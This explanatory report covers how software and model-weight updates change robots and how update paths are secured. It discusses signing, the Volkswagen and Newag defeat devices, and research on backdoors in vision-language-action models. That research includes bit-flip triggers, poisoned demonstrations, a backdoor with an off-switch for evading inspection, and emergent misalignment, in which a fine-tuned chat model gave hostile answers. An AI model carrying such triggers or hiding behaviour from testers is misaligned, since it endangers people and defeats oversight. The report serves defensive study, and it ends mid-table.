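# Control of AI and robot software updates: how one code change alters a device, and how the update path is protected

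## What an update is and the path it travels to a robot

A software update replaces some or all of the software on a device after its sale. A robot's software sets how it walks, how much force its arm can apply, and who can connect to it, so an update can change any of these. Many robots take over-the-air updates, which arrive by network instead of by cable or workshop visit. The update path is every step between a proposed change and the device that runs it. All the devices that take updates from the same source make up a fleet.

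The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, shows how much of a machine an update can reach. It stands 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms, costs from $13,500 and has between 23 and 43 joint motors, depending on the version. Unitree advertises "Continuous OTA [over-the-air] Software Upgrade and Update". The EDU version, for developers, contains two computers. According to Unitree's developer documentation, one runs the company's own motion control program and is closed to the public, and owners can program the other. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches took a G1 apart, copied its file system and recorded its network traffic. His employer, Alias Robotics, develops robot security software, so it has an interest in finding problems, but the inventory of parts below is mostly description.

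### What can change after sale

The lowest layer is the start-up code, the first program to run when the power comes on. It loads everything else, so whoever replaces it controls what the robot runs from then on. Mayoral-Vilches lists weaknesses in the start-up sequence of the G1's main chip that could let a person with physical access insert code there. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports that a USB cable and a publicly available tool are enough to rewrite the start-up code on the Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot.

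The next layer is firmware, the software stored on a device that runs its hardware, including the small controllers for motors and sensors. Motor firmware turns an instruction such as "hold the knee at this angle" into electric current, and an error there distorts every movement, even if the programs above it work well. Camera firmware determines what images those programs receive. Makers and operators often replace firmware separately from the other layers. Intel's *OTA Updates* uses RealSense camera firmware as its worked example of a remote update, and the G1 carries a camera from the same family. *D1 modules OTA*, from the manual of a different robot, describes a motor update in which the owner stops the main software, lays the robot prone and runs a dedicated tool.

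The operating system divides processor time, memory and hardware access among programs. The G1 uses Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux, with a kernel adapted for precise timing. Timing matters more for a legged robot than for an office computer. Sabouri (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that four-legged robots correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make one miss a foothold on stairs. An operating system change that delayed the balance program for that long could plausibly have the same effect.

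A program named master_service runs on top of the operating system and starts and supervises the other programs. It starts the network and the update service before any program that moves the robot. The update service fetches and installs new software, so a change to this service can alter the conditions under which the robot accepts every later change.

The control programs include ai_sport, the main controller for walking, and others that estimate the robot's posture, switch between modes of movement, drive the hands and handle speech. *Unitree Explore App*, a user's notes on the robot's phone app, records separate version numbers for these modules (8.4.2.222 for ai_sport, 1.0.0.1 for the mode switcher), which suggests that Unitree can replace one without changing the others. New versions can add functions that buyers did not originally get, such as the one described in *Unitree G1 Firmware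 Update Adds Training Mode*, an announcement from the reseller RoboStore. The *G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the German distributor, documents two firmware revisions of the same robot. Developers can also switch ai_sport off and command each joint directly. A wiki page, *unitree g1*, warns against sending ai_sport commands and direct joint commands at the same time, since the robot may try to execute both and move unsafely.

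Settings are values that programs read when they start. On the G1, encrypted settings files list which services start automatically, which start only on demand and which never start. Another file holds the address of the server that the robot reports to. Editing that address redirects the robot's reports without changing any program code.

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs, are a separate layer because they can change while the program around them stays the same. *Unitree G1*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, shows how little the owner has to do. One command option selects which of two walking controllers the robot uses, and another names a set of weights for a vision-language-action model, an AI model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The owner connects to the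 developer computer inside the robot, so these changes don't pass through Unitree's update service.

The last layer is outside the robot. According to Unitree's documentation, its cloud service collects operating data for fault detection, supports remote operation and delivers system upgrades. A related web service records which user account belongs to which robot. Unitree can change these services on its own servers without installing anything on the device. Unitree also states that the G1 connects to the cloud only after the user authorises it. This is hard to reconcile with Mayoral-Vilches's findings, as he recorded connections within five seconds of start-up on the robot he examined and found no way to opt out.

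### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most protection on the update path relies on a few mathematical tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. If an owner's downloaded copy of an update has a different hash from the one the maker published on its website, the owner does not have the maker's file.

A hash does not show who made a file, because anyone who alters an update can compute a new hash and send the two together. A checksum, a simpler fingerprint designed to catch accidental damage, has the same weakness. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a security study of consumer robots, found that a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that the user wears) accepted unsigned firmware updates protected only by a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values.

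With a shared secret key, the calculation includes a secret that both the maker and the device hold, so the device can check that someone who knows the key prepared the file. For example, a garage door and its remote control may share a code, and a thief who copies the code from the remote can open the door. If a maker puts the same key in every robot, anyone who takes one robot apart can get the key for all of them. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a disclosure by the security research group AHA!, reports that Unitree's update packages have this weakness. It adds that no public method exists for installing an altered package on a robot without the owner's knowledge.

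Public and private keys solve that problem by separating signing from checking. The maker keeps the private key, which creates digital signatures, and puts the matching public key in every device. The public key can only check signatures, so a thief who extracts it from a robot cannot use it to sign software. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, describe the usual procedure, in which the producer computes a hash of the software and signs it with the private key, and the recipient uses the public key to confirm who signed the software and that it hasn't changed since.

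One common scheme, RSA, works with remainders. In an example with small numbers, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of an update is 4. The maker raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The robot raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The check succeeds because this matches the hash that the robot computed from the file. An altered file with the hash 9 would fail because 9 does not match 4. To work out the private key from the public one, a forger must find the prime factors of 33. This is easy for 33, but no existing computer can do it for the 600-digit numbers in real use.

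A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key (the private key a maker uses to sign updates) signed exactly these bytes, but not that the software is safe or that the signer had permission.

### The seven steps

Engineers divide the path in different ways. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages for self-driving cars, from hazard analysis to monitoring on the road. Seven steps are enough to follow a single change.

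1. Write. A person or a program edits code or a setting, or trains new model weights. Power lies with everyone who can propose a change, including the strangers who maintain the outside components that the maker builds in.
2. Review. Someone other than the author reads the change, and automated tests run on it. Power lies with whoever can approve a change, and also with whoever can skip the review.
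3. Build. A build system turns the readable source code into the file that the device's processor runs. The people who administer that system can add something that no reviewer ever saw.
4. Sign. The maker hashes the finished file and signs it. Whoever holds the signing key can make any file at all pass as genuine.
5. Deliver. Servers offer the file to the fleet or to selected devices. Their operators cannot alter a signed file unnoticed, but they can withhold it, or send an old one.
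6. Install. The update service on the device checks the file and writes it to storage. Power lies with the authors of that check, with the owner if the owner can refuse or postpone the update, and with anyone who can write to the storage by another route.
7. Start. At the next start-up, the start-up code loads the new software. Power lies with whoever controls that code, since it can load something else.

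Kalu and Davis count the parties a recipient has to trust. Direct delivery involves two, the producer and the user. A central download site adds a third, and a copy of that site or a company's internal store adds a fourth. Each added party creates another place where someone can swap the file, so a signature that travels with the file matters more as the chain gets longer.

On the G1's closed computer, Unitree controls nearly everything from writing the software to delivering it, apart from outside components such as Ubuntu. The car industry has tried to divide that control. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a paper on vehicle updates, describes Uptane, the industry's standard framework, as a separation of trust. One repository holds the approved software and a second, the director, assigns versions to particular vehicles, so an intruder who takes over only the director cannot supply their own software.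 Each control unit in the car also sends back a signed report with the hash of its current firmware.

### Why the path is a security boundary

A security boundary is a point where a system must decide whether to trust what comes from outside it. The update path is an unusually consequential one because a robot has no independent way to evaluate a new walking program, so it runs any program that passes the update check. An update that passes can also replace the check itself.

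The second reason is reach. Someone who gets a harmful change through the signing step controls every robot that installs it, without going near any of them, whereas breaking into a single robot gives control of only that one. Design choices affect this reach. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, whose units each have their own cryptographic keys, with Unitree robots that shared credentials across the fleet. The physical stakes are considerable. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second carries 225 joules, about the energy of a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Haque and colleagues describe how, in a self-driving car, a compromised component in the obstacle-recognition software can corrupt route planning and cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

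A single decision to release an update could harm a whole fleet, but it can also fix a dangerous flaw in every robot in it. A maker that gave up updates to avoid the risk would leave every known flaw in place.

### Four causes of a bad change

A sound signature check will catch a file that an outside attacker changes after signing, but it gives no protection if the attacker gets in before the file is signed. Haque and colleagues list several ways attackers can do this, including malicious packages with names that imitate real ones, hijacked accounts of volunteer maintainers, and build systems that attackers have altered.

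An insider already has legitimate access, for example as an engineer who can approve changes or an administrator who can use the signing key. An update they tamper with therefore carries a genuine signature. Requiring a second person's approval at both review and signing limits what an insider can do.

The maker may also intend a change that the owner doesn't want, such as removing a function, collecting more data or restricting repairs. Every check on the path lets the change through, because the checks are designed to confirm that the maker wants it. Resistance has to come from the owner, a competitor or the law.

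A mistake is a change with an effect nobody wanted. Unitree's *Download Center* warns owners of the Go1, an older four-legged robot, that the robot cannot stand up or work if it runs new programs on early firmware. Unitree makes both the programs and the firmware, and only a test of that combination would reveal the problem.

Hidden access to a robot can look the same from outside, whatever its cause. Sabouri recounts the 2025 discovery that a service named CloudSail kept Unitree robots continuously connected to the manufacturer's servers, creating a potential backdoor (hidden access that someone has put into software) without the operator's knowledge. Unitree's download page for the Go1 offers a patch that removes tunnel services completely, "for greater security". Neither source establishes whether the company wanted the access, an employee added it or a support tool was left in by accident.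 The record of who wrote, approved, built and signed the software could settle the question, but the manufacturer keeps that record, not the owner.

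## How one edit to code or a setting changes what a robot does

The number of lines changed in a robot's software is a poor guide to how its behaviour will change, though makers usually track changes this way. Programmers can reorganise a thousand lines without altering the robot's movements, and changing one digit can make it drive into a person.

### Small edits, large effects

Suppose a wheeled robot brakes when the nearest obstacle is less than 1.0 metre away. Lowering that constant makes the robot brake later. If an engineer fits a new sensor that reports millimetres and forgets to convert its readings to metres, an obstacle half a metre away produces the reading 500. The program compares 500 with 1.0, and the robot doesn't brake.

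If a rule makes a robot brake when an obstacle is less than a set distance away, replacing "less than" with "greater than" makes the robot brake when the way is clear and drive when something is close. The first test run would expose that mistake, but an added condition can go unnoticed much longer. If someone adds "and the robot is in automatic mode" to the rule, it no longer applies when a person steers by remote control. That change may have been deliberate, so that an operator could push a door open. Developers also use settings to switch checks off while a robot is on the workbench. If such a setting goes out with the release, the check stays off, but a reviewer who reads only the program will see the rule unchanged.

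*CaRE* (Hossen, 2023) counts 622 settings in ArduCopter, an autopilot for drones, and more than 220 in the navigation software of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common toolkit for building robot programs. Twenty on-off settings allow more than a million combinations, so no maker can test every combination of several hundred settings.

Wrong settings make up a sizeable share of known faults. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) cites one study where they made up 27.25% of the bugs in self-driving software, and another where they made up 19.6% of the bugs in two drone autopilots. These are shares of the bugs researchers found, so they don't measure how often a wrong setting causes an accident.

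Programs usually reject settings that are plainly wrong, but they may not check them at all times. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) reports that a drone's control system still accepted an incorrect configuration after take-off, and the drone crashed. Changing the setting for the motion sensor's position, or for how strongly the drone corrects a tilt, could make the drone swing more and more widely. The July 2024 outage at the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed Windows computers around the world, also began with a faulty configuration file rather than a new program.

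### Stopping distance: a worked example

In an invented example, the wheeled robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it slows by 2 metres a second every second.

The robot travels 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 metres while reacting. Its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres. It therefore needs 0.71 metres to stop.

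The obstacle threshold is the distance at which the program commands the robot to brake. With a threshold of 1.0 metre, the robot stops with 0.29 metres to spare. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, it travels 0.15 metres before braking begins, which leaves 0.35 metres for braking. Its speed at the obstacle is the square root of 1.5² − (2 × 2 × 0.35), or about 0.92 metres a second. With a threshold of 0.10 metres, it reaches the obstacle after 0.07 seconds, before it starts to brake, and hits it at full speed.

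| Obstacle threshold | Distance left for braking | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m | 0.85 m | Stops 0.29 m short |
| 0.5 m | 0.35 m | Hits at about 0.92 m/s |
| 0.10 m | None | Hits at 1.5 m/s |

The three results come from changing one number in a settings file. The program is the same each time, and a device that checks signatures would accept any of the three files if the maker had signed it.

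A small edit can cause harm even when a larger one before it caused none. If the threshold is lowered from 1.0 to 0.75 metres, the robot still stops in time, with a smaller gap. Lowering it by another 0.10 metres, to 0.65, causes a collision at 0.5 metres a second. After seeing no harm from the first cut, an engineer could easily assume that the second was safe too.

An edit that leaves the threshold alone can also cause a collision. Suppose the threshold stays at 1.0 metre and someone raises the top speed to 2 metres a second, perhaps to make deliveries faster. The robot travels 0.2 metres while reacting and needs another 1.0 metre to brake, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.89 metres a second. A reviewer who looked only at the obstacle settings would find nothing wrong. If the robot has an independent safety limit that this file cannot override, that limit could still prevent the collision.

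### Volkswagen: software that detected the test

Putting a box in front of the robot would reveal the two dangerous thresholds, because they apply at every stop. But a condition in the code can hide a dangerous threshold from this test. If the program used a threshold of 1.0 metre at the maker's test site and 0.10 metres everywhere else, the robot would pass every test at the site.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with this kind of software in the United States for several years. Regulators measured emissions while the car ran on rollers and followed a published speed profile. The standard American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out from the engine software how the cars distinguished this test from ordinary driving.

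When the engine started, the controller entered test mode if temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. It then compared the distance travelled at each moment with upper and lower limits stored for each known test. If the car went outside the limits for one test, the controller ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out all of them, it switched to road mode. Some later versions added a steering check to the loosest limits. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second also ruled out those tests, because a car on rollers does not need to be steered.

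The mode affected fuel injection and, in many versions, how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating more gas lowers nitrogen oxide emissions but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although it was required to last 120,000. Lowering nitrogen oxide emissions on the road would therefore have made the filter fail early.

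Whether the test detection worked depended on settings. The supplier, Bosch, wrote the engine software, and carmakers adapted it by filling in constants. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. A carmaker could disable the check for a particular test by entering limits that no drive could meet. The researchers found the detection code in 406 of the 924 firmware files they analysed. At least one set of limits was active in 333 of these, and every set was disabled in the other 73.

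The researchers also found a simpler condition in the Fiat 500X, a timer that made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device (the legal term for such software) when they published.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, whose statement of facts Volkswagen accepted as true, describes how the company later used an update to make its test detection more precise. Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They decided that cars should start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test, and they activated the steering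 check. Volkswagen installed the new software in new cars and later, during maintenance, in customers' existing cars. Employees falsely told regulators and customers that the 2014 update was meant to improve the cars.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), exposed the difference between the two modes by comparing emissions on the road with those on rollers. On the road, two of the three cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014 and gave California's regulators false explanations for more than a year. The regulators then threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told them that some cars treated emissions differently on the rollers, and on 3 September the company admitted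 to the defeat device.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. It paid a further $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

The law is less settled for other carmakers. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. The manufacturers claimed legal exemptions. In July 2026 an English High Court judge, Sara Cockerill, ruled on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026)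 reports that she limited the term "defeat device" to devices whose purpose is to make the emissions controls work differently when the car senses the test, so claimants must prove what the software was for. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) adds that she found such devices in various Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën vehicles but none in the sampled Fords, Renaults or Nissans. Appeals are likely, and a separate trial on damages is due in October 2026.

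### Newag: trains that stopped in other firms' workshops

In the Polish case, the alleged trigger was a repair instead of a test. Lower Silesian Railways runs Impuls trains made by Newag. Railway Technology reports that in 2022 the railway sent four of them for maintenance to an independent company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), which ran into unexplained software problems. According to RAILTARGET, SPS tried to tow a train that would not move with a working one, and the working train stopped too. Another Impuls failed in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable.

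Newag said a "safety system" had caused the stoppages, but the 20,000 pages of production documentation did not mention one. SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of hackers who look for security flaws.

According to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), the group's analysis of the software pointed to two conditions that locked a train. One was standing idle for too many days, which the software tracked with a counter. The other was being at an independent workshop, which the software recognised by satellite positioning. A train in daily service would meet neither condition, but a train in another firm's workshop for a long inspection could meet both. The hackers got the trains running again.

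Newag denies programming its trains to penalise customers who use other workshops. It argues in court documents that outsiders who interfere with the code could endanger passengers. The Tech Tribune reports that the company also calls the allegations slander and part of an illegal "black PR" campaign by competitors.

Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in Warsaw and Gdańsk. It seeks more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for alleged harm to its reputation. Both cases were still under way in March 2026. Poland's competition office has opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices.

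*Newag admits* reports that when the copyright case opened in August 2024, Newag acknowledged that the Dragon Sector hackers had not modified the trains' software. If so, Dragon Sector can't have added the locks or made the code less safe. The concession does not establish who wrote the locks or why. The evidence against Newag is weaker than the evidence against Volkswagen, because Newag has not admitted to adding the locks and the detailed account of the code comes from people it is suing. Spider's Web reports, though, that expert witnesses and security specialists also describe the locks as deliberate.

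### What tests can reveal about a hidden condition

A test can prove that something is wrong with a device, but passing it shows only that the device behaved well under the test conditions. If the wheeled robot stops correctly 3,000 times in a row, a statistician could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one stop in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble real use. If the program uses the 0.10-metre threshold only away from the test site, the tests do not resemble real use, and three million more stops at the site would not reveal the problem.

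Testers can find more by varying the conditions. Running a Fiat 500X for an hour would take it past the timer. Testers could set a train's clock forward or give it the coordinates of a rival's workshop. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method of this kind, which uses vehicle tests to find suspicious emissions settings without reading the code. But testers have to guess what the condition depends on. If a robot misbehaved on only one day of the year and in only one of 1,000 cities, they would have 365,000 combinations to try.

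Reading the software avoids much of this guessing. Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches engine firmware for pairs of limits on distance over time and compares them with the published tests. It took under two minutes per file on average, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. But they designed it to find Volkswagen's method, and it does not look for a plain timer like Fiat's. They found that timer by examining the firmware by hand, using Bosch documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had shared online.

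Even a reader with the full code needs to know which conditions are suspicious, because ordinary robot software has many legitimate conditions, such as those for low batteries, slippery floors or overheating motors. Bosch's documents call Volkswagen's test detection the "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that suggests noise control. The match between its limits and the official tests revealed its purpose. A reader can make such a comparison only if the condition is written out somewhere in the code or settings. A trigger in an AI model's weights is not written out this way.

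## Changing behaviour through model weights

In a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model, the program turns the camera image and the instruction into numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function. The last layer outputs the movement as numbers. A typical model for a robot arm outputs the next eight steps at once, each with three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

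The program runs the same way with any weights of the right size. New weights can make a cube-sorting arm fold towels or drop whatever it holds, and a reviewer who compares the old and new programs will find no difference.

### Why a reviewer can't read a weight file

A line of code such as "brake if the obstacle is nearer than 1.0 metre" names the things it deals with, whereas a weight is only a number whose effect depends on the weights around it.

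An invented model with four weights shows the problem. It drives a cart at a base speed of 1 metre a second and has two inputs, "red" and "round", each of which is 1 if the object ahead has that property and 0 if it doesn't. The model multiplies "red" by 0.2 and "round" by 0.1, adds the products and subtracts 1.5. If the result is negative, the model replaces it with zero. It then multiplies the result by −0.3 and adds that to the base speed. Even for a red, round object, the result before replacement is −1.2, so the model always adds zero and the cart always drives at 1 metre a second.

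Now someone changes 0.2 and 0.1 to 1, and −0.3 to −4. A red box or a green ball gives 1 − 1.5, which is below zero, so the cart drives on as before. A red ball gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and 0.5 × −4 = −2, so the cart reverses at 1 metre a second. The file now contains a trigger, but no "if" and no mention of red balls. Changing only the first two weights would slow the cart to 0.85 metres a second in front of a red ball, and changing only the last would have no effect. A reviewer who checked the edits one at a time would therefore probably pass them all.

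In a real model, nobody has labelled the inputs to each step. OpenVLA, a widely used open model for robot arms, has about 7 billion weights, and reading them at one per second would take more than 220 years. Comparing the new file with the old one doesn't help much after retraining, because training usually changes a large share of the weights slightly. Compressing a model to fit a robot's computer also changes most of the weights. A reviewer can at least read a changed text instruction, like the one that altered the answers of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

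### FlipVLA: a backdoor in 68 bits

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, tested how small a harmful change to the weights could be. They altered 68 bits (single 0s or 1s) in each of two models, OpenVLA-OFT (a faster version of OpenVLA) and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Each weight in their OpenVLA-OFT experiments takes up 16 bits, so the change affected at most 68 of that model's billions of weights, and about one in every 1.6 billion of its bits.

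Changing one bit of a weight can change its value slightly or enormously, depending on which bit it is. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, changing the sign bit gives −0.5, and changing the bit after the sign gives a number with 39 digits.

The trigger was a red mug unrelated to the task. The researchers tested the models in LIBERO, a simulator in which an arm moves objects on a tabletop. Its four task suites vary the layout, objects, goal and task length. The table gives the share of tasks the arm completed before and after the change.

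| Model and suite | Red mug in view | No added object | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.18% → 9.86% | 97.60% → 98.00% | 90.22% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 90.02% → 1.00% | 96.20% → 96.00% | 98.68% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 96.61% → 0.00% | 99.50% → 98.50% | 98.99% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 75.50% → 2.00% | 95.00% → 94.50% | 96.84% |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 95.00% → 7.50% | 96.50% → 97.00% | 92.58% |
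| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 88.50% → 5.00% | 98.00% → 96.50% | 92.91% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 97.00% → 0.00% | 98.50% → 99.00% | 100.00% |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 77.50% → 5.50% | 90.00% → 91.00% | 93.94% |

Attack success is the relative drop in the arm's success when the mug is in view, multiplied by the fraction of its normal success that remains. In the first row, success with the mug falls by 89.9% of its original value and normal success rises by a factor of 1.004, giving an attack success of 90.2%.

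Without the red mug, the success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in four of the eight cases it rose. Chance would produce differences this small in a few hundred runs, so a buyer who tested the arm without the mug would have no reason to reject the altered version.

The change has two parts, much like the cart example. One makes an internal value rise when the mug is in view and stay near zero otherwise, and the other turns that value into a large disturbance of the arm's movements. The models already contained values that respond to particular objects, so the researchers didn't need to teach them what a mug looks like. In 400 runs with the mug in view, the original GR00T model succeeded 380 times. It succeeded 380 or 379 times with only one part of the change, and 30 times with both.

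The response was fairly specific to the red mug. Red objects of other shapes left task success between 81.25% and 100%. Task success was 94.44% with a blue mug next to a red box, so the model was not simply combining "red" and "mug" from different objects. Orange mugs confused the model somewhat, with task success between 64.85% and 82.85%. The position of the red mug made little difference, and a half-size mug still gave 81.03% attack success.

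The result depends on which bits are flipped, not only on how many. When the researchers flipped 68 bits of OpenVLA-OFT at random, the arm failed every task, with or without the mug. The most basic test would have caught that, so accidental corruption of a weight file is likely to be noticed at once.

The experiment assumes an attacker who has the model's full design and weights, can read its internal values while it runs, can change chosen bits, and can put the trigger object in front of the robot. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bits could be changed with Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, but they did not carry out their attack that way. They also had to prepare a separate alteration for each model and suite, and they ran every test in simulation. The attack makes the arm fail at its task, but it doesn't make the arm perform another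 action chosen by the attacker.

The first assumption is easy to meet for a robot that uses a public model unchanged, because anyone can download the weights. If the maker has retrained the model privately, the attacker needs the retrained file. An insider with access to the release could meet most of the assumptions without tampering with memory.

### Backdoors put in by training

Most research on backdoors in these models uses training instead of direct edits. Robot models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of an arm doing a task, usually under a person's control. In data poisoning, an attacker adds demonstrations in which the trigger is present and the arm does something other than the task. Makers commonly fine-tune a public model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of their own demonstrations. An attacker can poison that set or publish a model that is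 already poisoned.

Making a robot arm fail is much easier than making it do something specific. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested existing backdoors, which on average made the arm fail or freeze in well over 90% of simulated runs. The researchers then built a backdoor to make the arm carry out a whole sequence chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 4% of the training demonstrations, and the trigger was a popcorn container on the table together with the word "magic" in the instruction. Across three models and the four LIBERO suites, the arm carried out the chosen sequence in 58.4% of runs with the trigger, ranging from 81.5% on the Object suite to 28.1% on the suite of long tasks.

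The researchers also trained a model for a physical Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints. The normal instruction was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained the word "magic", the arm was supposed to put a piece of fried chicken on the plate or, in a second model, in the rubbish bin. It did so in 50% of trials, and normal performance was 60%. An older backdoor, meant to open the gripper, either opened it or froze the arm in more than 90% of simulated runs but only 20% of trials on the physical arm. Simulated success rates are therefore a poor guide to how a backdoor will affect a real machine.

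*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the poisoned share to 1%. The trigger was an object that the arm was meant to pick up and put on a plate, whatever the instruction said. Across four models and the same four suites, the arm did this in 78.2% of runs with the trigger, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method at the same poisoned share. Without the trigger, its task success rate averaged 3.8 percentage points below the published figures for clean models.

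On a physical PiPER arm, the researchers used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. With the trigger in view, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for the clean model. The attacker also controlled the training method and had tuned the trigger's appearance to the model. With an untuned trigger, the attack's success rate in one simulated suite fell from 86.4% to 20.4%. Poisoned recordings alone would probably do less.

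The state of an ordinary object, such as a cup standing upside down, can trigger a backdoor. In *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), more than 95% of tasks on the Goal suite failed when the cup was inverted, compared with about 10% when it was upright or on its side. One version of the attack locks the arm in a fixed pose. Another adds a small constant error to the start of each movement, so the arm narrowly misses what it is reaching for, which would look like poor calibration to a technician. In the paper's scenario, the attacker retrains a public model and releases it as an improved version, and everyone who builds on it inherits the backdoor.

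*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds a way to turn the backdoor behaviour off. In the simplest version, the trigger is a particular starting pose plus a code word in the instruction. A different code word makes the robot behave normally, even in the same pose. An attacker who knew an inspection was coming could use the second word to hide the backdoor, even if the inspector tested the correct pose.

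The evidence for these suppressible backdoors is weaker than for the others. The researchers poisoned 20% of the demonstrations, a large share. The two versions with an off switch succeeded 63% to 71% of the time on the first model, but success meant only that the first predicted movement was close to the intended wrong one, measured on 100 recorded frames. On OpenVLA, the same two versions reached only 24% to 50%. The researchers scripted their demonstration on a physical arm by hand to illustrate the idea, without running a poisoned model. The off switch worked well, with the wrong movement appearing in 0% of frames on the first model and at most 3% on OpenVLA.

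### Harm without an attacker

Retraining a model for one purpose can also make it behave worse in unrelated ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. When they asked it eight selected questions on other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% of the retrained model's answers were harmful or hostile.

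In comparison runs, a model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the requests explained that it was for a security class. The code in the two insecure sets was identical, so a reviewer who checked only the code could not have told which set would cause the change.

The effect can also depend on a trigger. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if a certain marker appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it.

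Later work confirmed the effect and showed that its size varies widely. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, fine-tuned nine newer open models on insecure code, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired an affected model, but a developer has to notice the problem first.

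These experiments measured only written answers, so they do not show that a robot arm retrained on sloppy demonstrations will start to hit people. But vision-language-action models usually start from a model trained on images and text, and makers adapt them with the same kind of narrow fine-tuning. An update meant to improve one task may therefore change behaviour on others.

### Detecting and removing a backdoor

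Researchers have tried several ways to remove a backdoor or to block it while the robot runs. The table shows how each defence affected attack success in simulation and how much it reduced normal performance.

| Defence | Attack success | Normal success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 further training steps on clean data (Huang and colleagues) | 86.4% → 73.4% | 95.2% → 90.2% |
| 10,000 further training steps on clean data (An and colleagues) | 100% → 67.7% | 94.0% → 94.7% |
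| Slight blurring of the camera image (Huang and colleagues) | 86.4% → 72.6% | 95.2% → 91.0% |
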